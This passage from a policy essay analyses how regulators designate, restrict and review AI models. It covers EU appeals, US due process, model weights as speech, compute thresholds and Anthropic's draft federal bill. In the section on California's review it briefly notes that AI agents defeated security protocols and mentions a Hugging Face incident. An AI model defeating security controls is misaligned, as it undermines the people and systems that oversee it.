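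If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold, the duties begin when it informs the provider. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each unsuccessful one. Each request must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the original designation was wrong should challenge it in court instead.

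A provider would normally have about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Suing does not suspend the decision, but the court can suspend it in urgent cases. Judges usually allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, so a challenge based on a clear factual error or missing reasons would have a better chance than one based on a close dispute about capabilities. The EU courts have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase under *Article 101*. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

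*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedures for fines. The European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the answer can be up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider sees the documents cited in those findings with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full versions if they agree not to share them. American officials could use a similar arrangement for sensitive test results.

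In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens such proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The regulation sets no time limit on these interim measures. Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* partly makes up for this by giving providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules. Those rules normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, officials can act first but must hear the provider as soon as possible and then promptly review the measure.

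### Use of the European procedure by late 2026

There seems to be no public example of a rebuttal, a designation below the threshold, or a request for reassessment. The first provider to seek an exemption will test how much the word "exceptionally" in Article 52 restricts exemptions. Providers may have little reason to try, because they have to comply while they wait for a decision and the largest ones couldn't plausibly deny that their models are advanced.

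The Commission has started with requests for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal ones on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received one, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

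In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen notes that before ordering this, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both processes give a developer a chance to argue with officials before they restrict its model, but the discussions are mostly private and outsiders can't judge how fair they are.

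### Security decisions in the United States

American developers have fewer guarantees when officials act for national security reasons. The June directive gave Anthropic written notice, but it didn't explain the threat or set out a way to contest the finding. Nine months earlier, Mark and Scher had considered the due process risks of an AI approval system negligible. They had in mind a system in which a statute would set out what developers can expect at each stage, and their view is easier to accept for that system than for an emergency letter.

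Due process protects a company only if it has a legitimate claim to what the government takes away. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize such a claim before a model exists, though a developer might argue that its spending had created a claim. They recommend that a licensing law specify when the claim begins. A company forced to withdraw a model it is already selling would have a stronger case than one waiting for permission to release a model.

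Courts also have limited power over export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law MetLife won under, which normally lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. In Changji Esquel v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its listing for alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit held that it could review only whether Commerce had clearly exceeded its legal authority, and refused to suspend the listing. Commerce's rules allow appeals of many decisions to the under secretary who runs the export control bureau. In June 2026 this was Jeffrey Kessler, so Anthropic would have been asking him to overrule his own bureau.

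Constitutional claims are still possible. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit couldn't review his judgment that the purchase threatened national security, but it ruled that the company should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, even though Ralls had completed the purchase without first seeking the government's approval. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to demand the unclassified part of the case against its model, even if no judge would review the security assessment itself.

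This would help less when nearly all the evidence is secret. According to Conner, it is unclear who has access to the federal AI framework, so a developer may be unable to tell whether officials followed their own rules. In Kadi, a case about a Saudi businessman on a terrorism sanctions list, the EU's highest court ruled in 2013 that judges could examine secret evidence. If officials withheld it from the court, the judges would decide the case on the remaining evidence. American judges can also read classified evidence in private, but this would exclude the developer's engineers, who are often best placed to notice an error in a test.

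Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Courts have enforced some of those limits, as in Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic, but that ruling came six months after the designation. A restriction lasting a few weeks could end before any judge rules on it.

Ending a restriction doesn't automatically end a lawsuit challenging it. After the government took Yonas Fikre off the no-fly list, it argued that his case was over. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let the case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. A company affected by a temporary AI restriction could similarly argue that its lawsuit should continue after the restriction ends if officials remain free to reimpose it.

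### Whether model weights are speech

A developer would be entitled to stronger procedures if releasing a model's weights counted as speech. The closest precedent is a case from the 1990s, when the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an export license before publishing an encryption program he had written. A trial court ruled in 1996 that the program's source code was speech, and a federal appeals panel agreed in 1999. The panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers can read, and did not decide whether the machine-readable version was also speech. The appeals court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government loosened its rules.

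Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights are billions of numbers that, like machine-readable code, make a program work but that nobody can read as a message. The best reply is that banning weights could suppress speech indirectly if a model's output is speech, as Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment*. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, even though neither is speech. But a newspaper uses paper to publish its own views, while a developer releasing weights usually doesn't know what people will use them to write, which makes the comparison weaker.

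If courts treated a release as speech, a licensing system would probably need the safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship. Freedman required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period, then either grant the license or go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. The court also had to rule promptly. The Supreme Court has since required less of permit systems that don't depend on the content of speech. A compute threshold might qualify for these looser requirements, since a FLOP count doesn't depend on what the model writes. A test of whether the model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen looks more like a rule about content.

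Mark and Scher think that an approval system could satisfy the First Amendment even if the amendment applies. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of models with downloadable weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide. This seems wise, because protections such as deadlines and quick court review would also reduce the harm from false positives. The main drawback is that officials might approve a dangerous model when time ran out, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

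### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

Courts have long let officials act before a hearing in emergencies. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because people might eat it before a hearing and the owner could sue for damages later if the inspectors were wrong.

Whether officials should withdraw a model before or after a hearing depends on how quickly it could cause harm. Suppose a hearing takes ten days, a model earns $1 billion a year, and there is a 13 percent chance that it is dangerous. Withdrawing the model first has an expected cost of about $24 million in sales lost because a safe model was withdrawn. If a dangerous model would cause $100 million of damage a day, leaving it available until the hearing ends has an expected cost of $130 million, so officials should withdraw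 it first. At $10 million a day, the expected cost of waiting is $13 million, so they should hold the hearing first. The two costs are equal at about $18 million a day, or more if customers' losses also count.

Courts don't use a formula like this, but the cases in which they let officials act before a hearing have several features in common. Officials have a real need to act quickly and some evidence beyond suspicion, the law tells them when they may act, and the company gets a prompt hearing afterward. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The law defined the dangers that justified closure, and officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days.

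Some AI emergencies would meet the first two conditions, since attackers can act quickly and a report showing that they could bypass a model's safeguards would be more than suspicion. The other two conditions depend on the law. The export control rules that Commerce used in June did not define a dangerous model or promise Anthropic a hearing by any date. The company was able to show its fixes to government testers, which was useful, but the government that had imposed the restriction also decided whether the fixes were good enough.

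A later hearing is also worth less to an AI developer than it was to Eldridge. He could have recovered every missed payment, but companies can seldom make the federal government pay for sales lost because of a regulatory mistake. This matters less the sooner the hearing is held.

Barry v. Barchi (1979) shows how a short restriction can end before it is reviewed. New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug, under a rule that presumed the trainer was responsible unless he proved otherwise. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension because the test was sufficient evidence for it. But state law set no deadline for a hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterwards to decide, so he could have served the whole suspension before getting a decision. The Court held that this violated due process. The June directive was in force for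 18 days, so a review on that timetable could also have come too late for Anthropic.

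## Setting and revising the threshold

A hearing can correct a mistake about one model, but a badly placed threshold causes the same mistake with every new model until someone changes it. Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports was set in the early 1970s, when that sum bought what nearly $80,000 buys today. Inflation has since tightened the rule without any decision by Congress, and banks now report deposits that the people who wrote it would have thought too small to matter.

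### Why a compute threshold drifts both ways

Inflation pushes the cash rule in only one direction, but a compute threshold can become outdated in two. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months while the European threshold has stayed the same, so more models cross it. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a growing number of dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

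Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, because one requires raising it and the other requires lowering it. Suppose 10^25 FLOP is the right threshold today, frontier compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. In three years, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP to keep covering only models near the frontier, but lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering every model with today's dangerous capabilities. The first figure is about 1,700 times the second.

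Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it targets. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold over time. SB 53 targets fixed amounts of harm, such as 50 deaths, and improvements in the best models don't make a pathogen less deadly. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but at 3.7 × 10^23 it would catch so many ordinary models that it would hardly work as a filter. Both growth rates are also rough estimates, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some leading developers' training runs have grown more slowly than outsiders thought.

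Proposals to change the thresholds point in opposite directions. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the current American figure, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to adopt the European figure.

### Methods of revision

| Method | Example | What a developer can predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | California's yearly recommendations to its legislature | The number, until a new law passes | Legislators can ignore the review |
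| Delegated rule-making | The Commission's power to amend 10^25 | The number, until officials change it | Officials may delay, or change it under pressure |
| Threshold relative to the frontier | A California bill aimed at the five fastest-moving labs | Little, because coverage depends on rivals | A dangerous model from a slower lab escapes |
| Automatic adjustment | Dollar limits that rise with inflation | The number for years ahead, if the formula uses fixed rates | The formula may be wrong |
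| Expiry date | American surveillance powers that lapse unless Congress renews them | The number until the expiry date, but not what follows | The rule can disappear through inaction |

Delegation is faster than waiting for a legislature, but officials may not use their power to revise a threshold. The Commission has been able to amend the European figure since the AI Act became law in 2024, and it is still 10^25. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have allowed for delay by keeping the original definition in force until a state agency set new compute thresholds by regulation. California Assembly staff described the attorney general's rule-making power, which the legislature later cut from SB 53, as a way to keep the bill responsive to technological change.

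LawAI, a legal research group, recommends that lawmakers assign updates to a capable body and give it the information and expertise it needs. It also recommends purpose clauses, which state what a law is for. These would be especially useful for compute thresholds, because officials need to know whether the threshold is meant to cover frontier models or a fixed level of danger before they can tell whether to raise or lower it.

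A threshold defined relative to the frontier never needs a new number, and it keeps the number of regulated firms manageable for a small agency. A recent California bill takes this approach, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to AI that improves itself, with the state's emergency services office adjusting the caps every quarter. But the sixth-fastest lab could come under the law simply because a rival slowed down. A threshold set at, say, a tenth of the largest training run would be even harder to predict, because developers seldom publish their compute and few would know where the threshold was.

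Automatic adjustment preserves predictability better. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation, which is easy because the government publishes a price index. No comparable index exists for training efficiency, so lawmakers would have to guess the rate. If a law divided its compute threshold by three each year but efficiency only doubled, the threshold would be about five times too low after four years. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a year, the high end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold would be more than 100 times too high.

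An expiry date pushes legislators to decide, but if they fail to, the result may be worse than an outdated threshold. Several Patriot Act surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on how to renew them. If an AI law lapsed in the same way, developers would have no duties under it. For light duties, SB 1047's default of keeping the old threshold is safer, because an outdated threshold adds little burden for developers of harmless models. Expiry is easier to justify for a ban, because an outdated threshold could keep harmless models off the market for years.

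For reporting and testing duties, it is probably best to delegate revision of the threshold to officials, with a required review date and a notice period. A new threshold could apply only to training runs that begin at least six months after officials announce it, so that the rules would not change for a developer partway through a run. Officials would still need a separate power to designate a dangerous model in the meantime.

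### The bank that failed below the new threshold

In 2018, Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the old threshold covered ordinary regional lenders that posed no danger to the financial system. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, Congress let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards where it thought them appropriate. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion to keep some requirements for these banks and relax or drop others. Both the higher threshold and the Fed's discretionary power were in place when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

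Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, then had well under $100 billion in assets. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of March 10. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading. The government had thus judged that a bank with less than $250 billion in assets had endangered the financial system.

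Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. He first blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage basic risks. He also found that Fed supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and slow to make it fix the problems they found. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Barr also blamed the Fed's 2019 rules and a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive.

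The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Barr's staff estimated that it would have been about 9 percent short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The bank would also have faced the Fed's stress tests sooner, since its first under the 2019 rules was not due until 2024. Barr concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

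Others drew firmer conclusions. Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the 2018 law for the collapse. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 rules as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had contributed to it. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, estimated from public data in March 2023 that the bank would have met the old liquidity rule. Defenders of the change could also point out that the Fed's 2022 stress test used a scenario of recession and falling interest rates, so it would probably have missed the bank's main weakness, and that no bank holds enough cash to survive losing most of its deposits in two days.

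These are good reasons to doubt that the old rules would have saved the bank during the run. They are weaker reasons to defend the new threshold, because the old rules could have helped before the run. A bank that is short of a required reserve has to explain how it will make up the difference, which is harder to put off than responding to a supervisor's criticism. Nobody can show whether this would have changed enough by March 2023 to save the bank.

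The case of Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying on regulators' discretion below a raised threshold. The Fed had the legal power to impose stricter standards on the bank but did not use it in time. Its 2019 rules also measured size as an average over four quarters, which makes window-dressing less useful but delays the response to a firm that triples in size in two years. AI regulators could have the same problem with developers that grow even faster. Raising the Commission's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and relying on designation to cover dangerous models below it would be safe only if the AI Office had the staff and the will to look for them.

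### California's November 2026 recommendations

California has moved towards covering more companies. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated security protocols. The Hugging Face incident had already shown that agents could do this. The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

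The recommendations, as summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would change most parts of the current law.

| Subject | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Testing | No required independent testing | Independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment |
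| Incidents | Mostly those that cause serious harm | Broader reporting |
| Shutdown | No state power to order one | Verified shutdown protocols at companies, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that designs its own successors | Covered only through general risk duties | A power to cap its development and use, and more transparency about automated AI research |

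The summary doesn't propose a new compute threshold, but baseline standards for "all AI companies" would make the number less important because companies below 10^26 would have duties too. That would address the complaint Newsom made in his 2024 veto about small, specialized models, but it would also remove the filter that limits false positives. If the baseline were a short list, such as reporting break-ins and being able to switch a model off, the cost to a small company would be low. Independent testing at every stage of training would be a heavy burden for a start-up with ten employees, so the state would probably need a threshold again for that duty, whatever proxy it chose.

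The shutdown power would depend on an emergency, not on a model's size. An official could therefore use it on a small model that a compute threshold would miss, but developers would find it harder to predict when the power would be used. The law would have to define an emergency and give the company a prompt hearing, as the surface-mining law in *Hodel* did.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide how much of it to adopt, and Congress could override the result.

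### The federal dispute over 10^25

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would cover developers that trained models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

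In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill translated the June proposal into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to the bill's reach. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On November 30 he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that richer labs could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according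 to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Anthropic's conditions exempt a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget, no matter how much compute it uses. In this respect the proposal is narrower than SB 53, which requires even a small developer to publish a transparency report once it deploys a model above 10^26. Sacks would be right about start-ups if compute were the only condition, because many can raise the money for a 10^25 run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 run costs $100 million, which implies about $10 million for a 10^25 run.

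Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a Chinese business analysis of the draft, counts only five firms that meet the conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count is probably too low, since Nvidia trained one of the models on Epoch AI's list and spends many billions of dollars a year on research, much of it related to AI. Even a dozen firms would be far short of most of Silicon Valley.

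The word "eventually" makes Sacks's claim more plausible. As chips get cheaper, nearly any software company will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and only the size conditions will limit which companies are covered. Many established companies now sell products with AI features, so a broad reading of "AI-derived" revenue could bring them above $500 million. The proposal adjusts that figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. It is also unclear whether a company "develops" a model above 10^25 FLOP when it modifies someone else's large open model. If it does, a fast-growing company could be covered without doing a large training run. But the companies at risk would be large or very well funded, not typical start-ups.

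Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is weaker, and he made it four days before McCandlish's disclosure. A compute condition at either 10^26 or 10^27 would miss the frontier Claude models that used less than 10^26. The size conditions already limit the list of companies, and the biggest developers are likely to have at least one model above 10^26, so choosing 10^26 instead of 10^25 would probably exempt few of them. It would mainly change which of their models count. That is a good argument for 10^25, provided that the size conditions stay in the bill.

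Anthropic's proposal has the opposite weakness to the one Sacks describes, because a lean company could train a dangerous model without earning $500 million or spending $1 billion. Better training methods will make this easier every year. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft for being hard to revise. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise the language on state laws, and that it is probably time to reconsider the level of harm at which a court could block a model.

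### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic would be one of the companies with the most duties under its own proposal, and the lower compute condition would cover more of its models, but it could still benefit. Huxiu argues that a federal law would reduce uncertainty before the company lists its shares and raise costs for later rivals as they grow into the size conditions. After the June directive, Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making officials go through a court. According to Hashim, the draft would require the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users (C in the error-cost formula). Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (B).

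Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to hold back smaller competitors. He wrote in August that it tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and pointed to the proposals' exemptions, as Fortune (2026) reported. The size conditions support him for today's small companies, but a company approaching $500 million in AI revenue would bear the fixed costs Sacks worries about. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of that company's revenue, compared with 0.02 percent for a developer earning $50 billion.

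Sacks also has a financial interest, because he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm whose start-up investments could gain from a higher threshold or from no law at all. Large companies that train mid-sized models would gain as well, since a higher compute threshold could exempt them entirely. Lawmakers could address much of his stated concern without changing 10^25. They could write the size conditions clearly, phase in the costlier duties as a company grows, and require the yearly review to report how many companies the law covers and how many of those are near the frontier.
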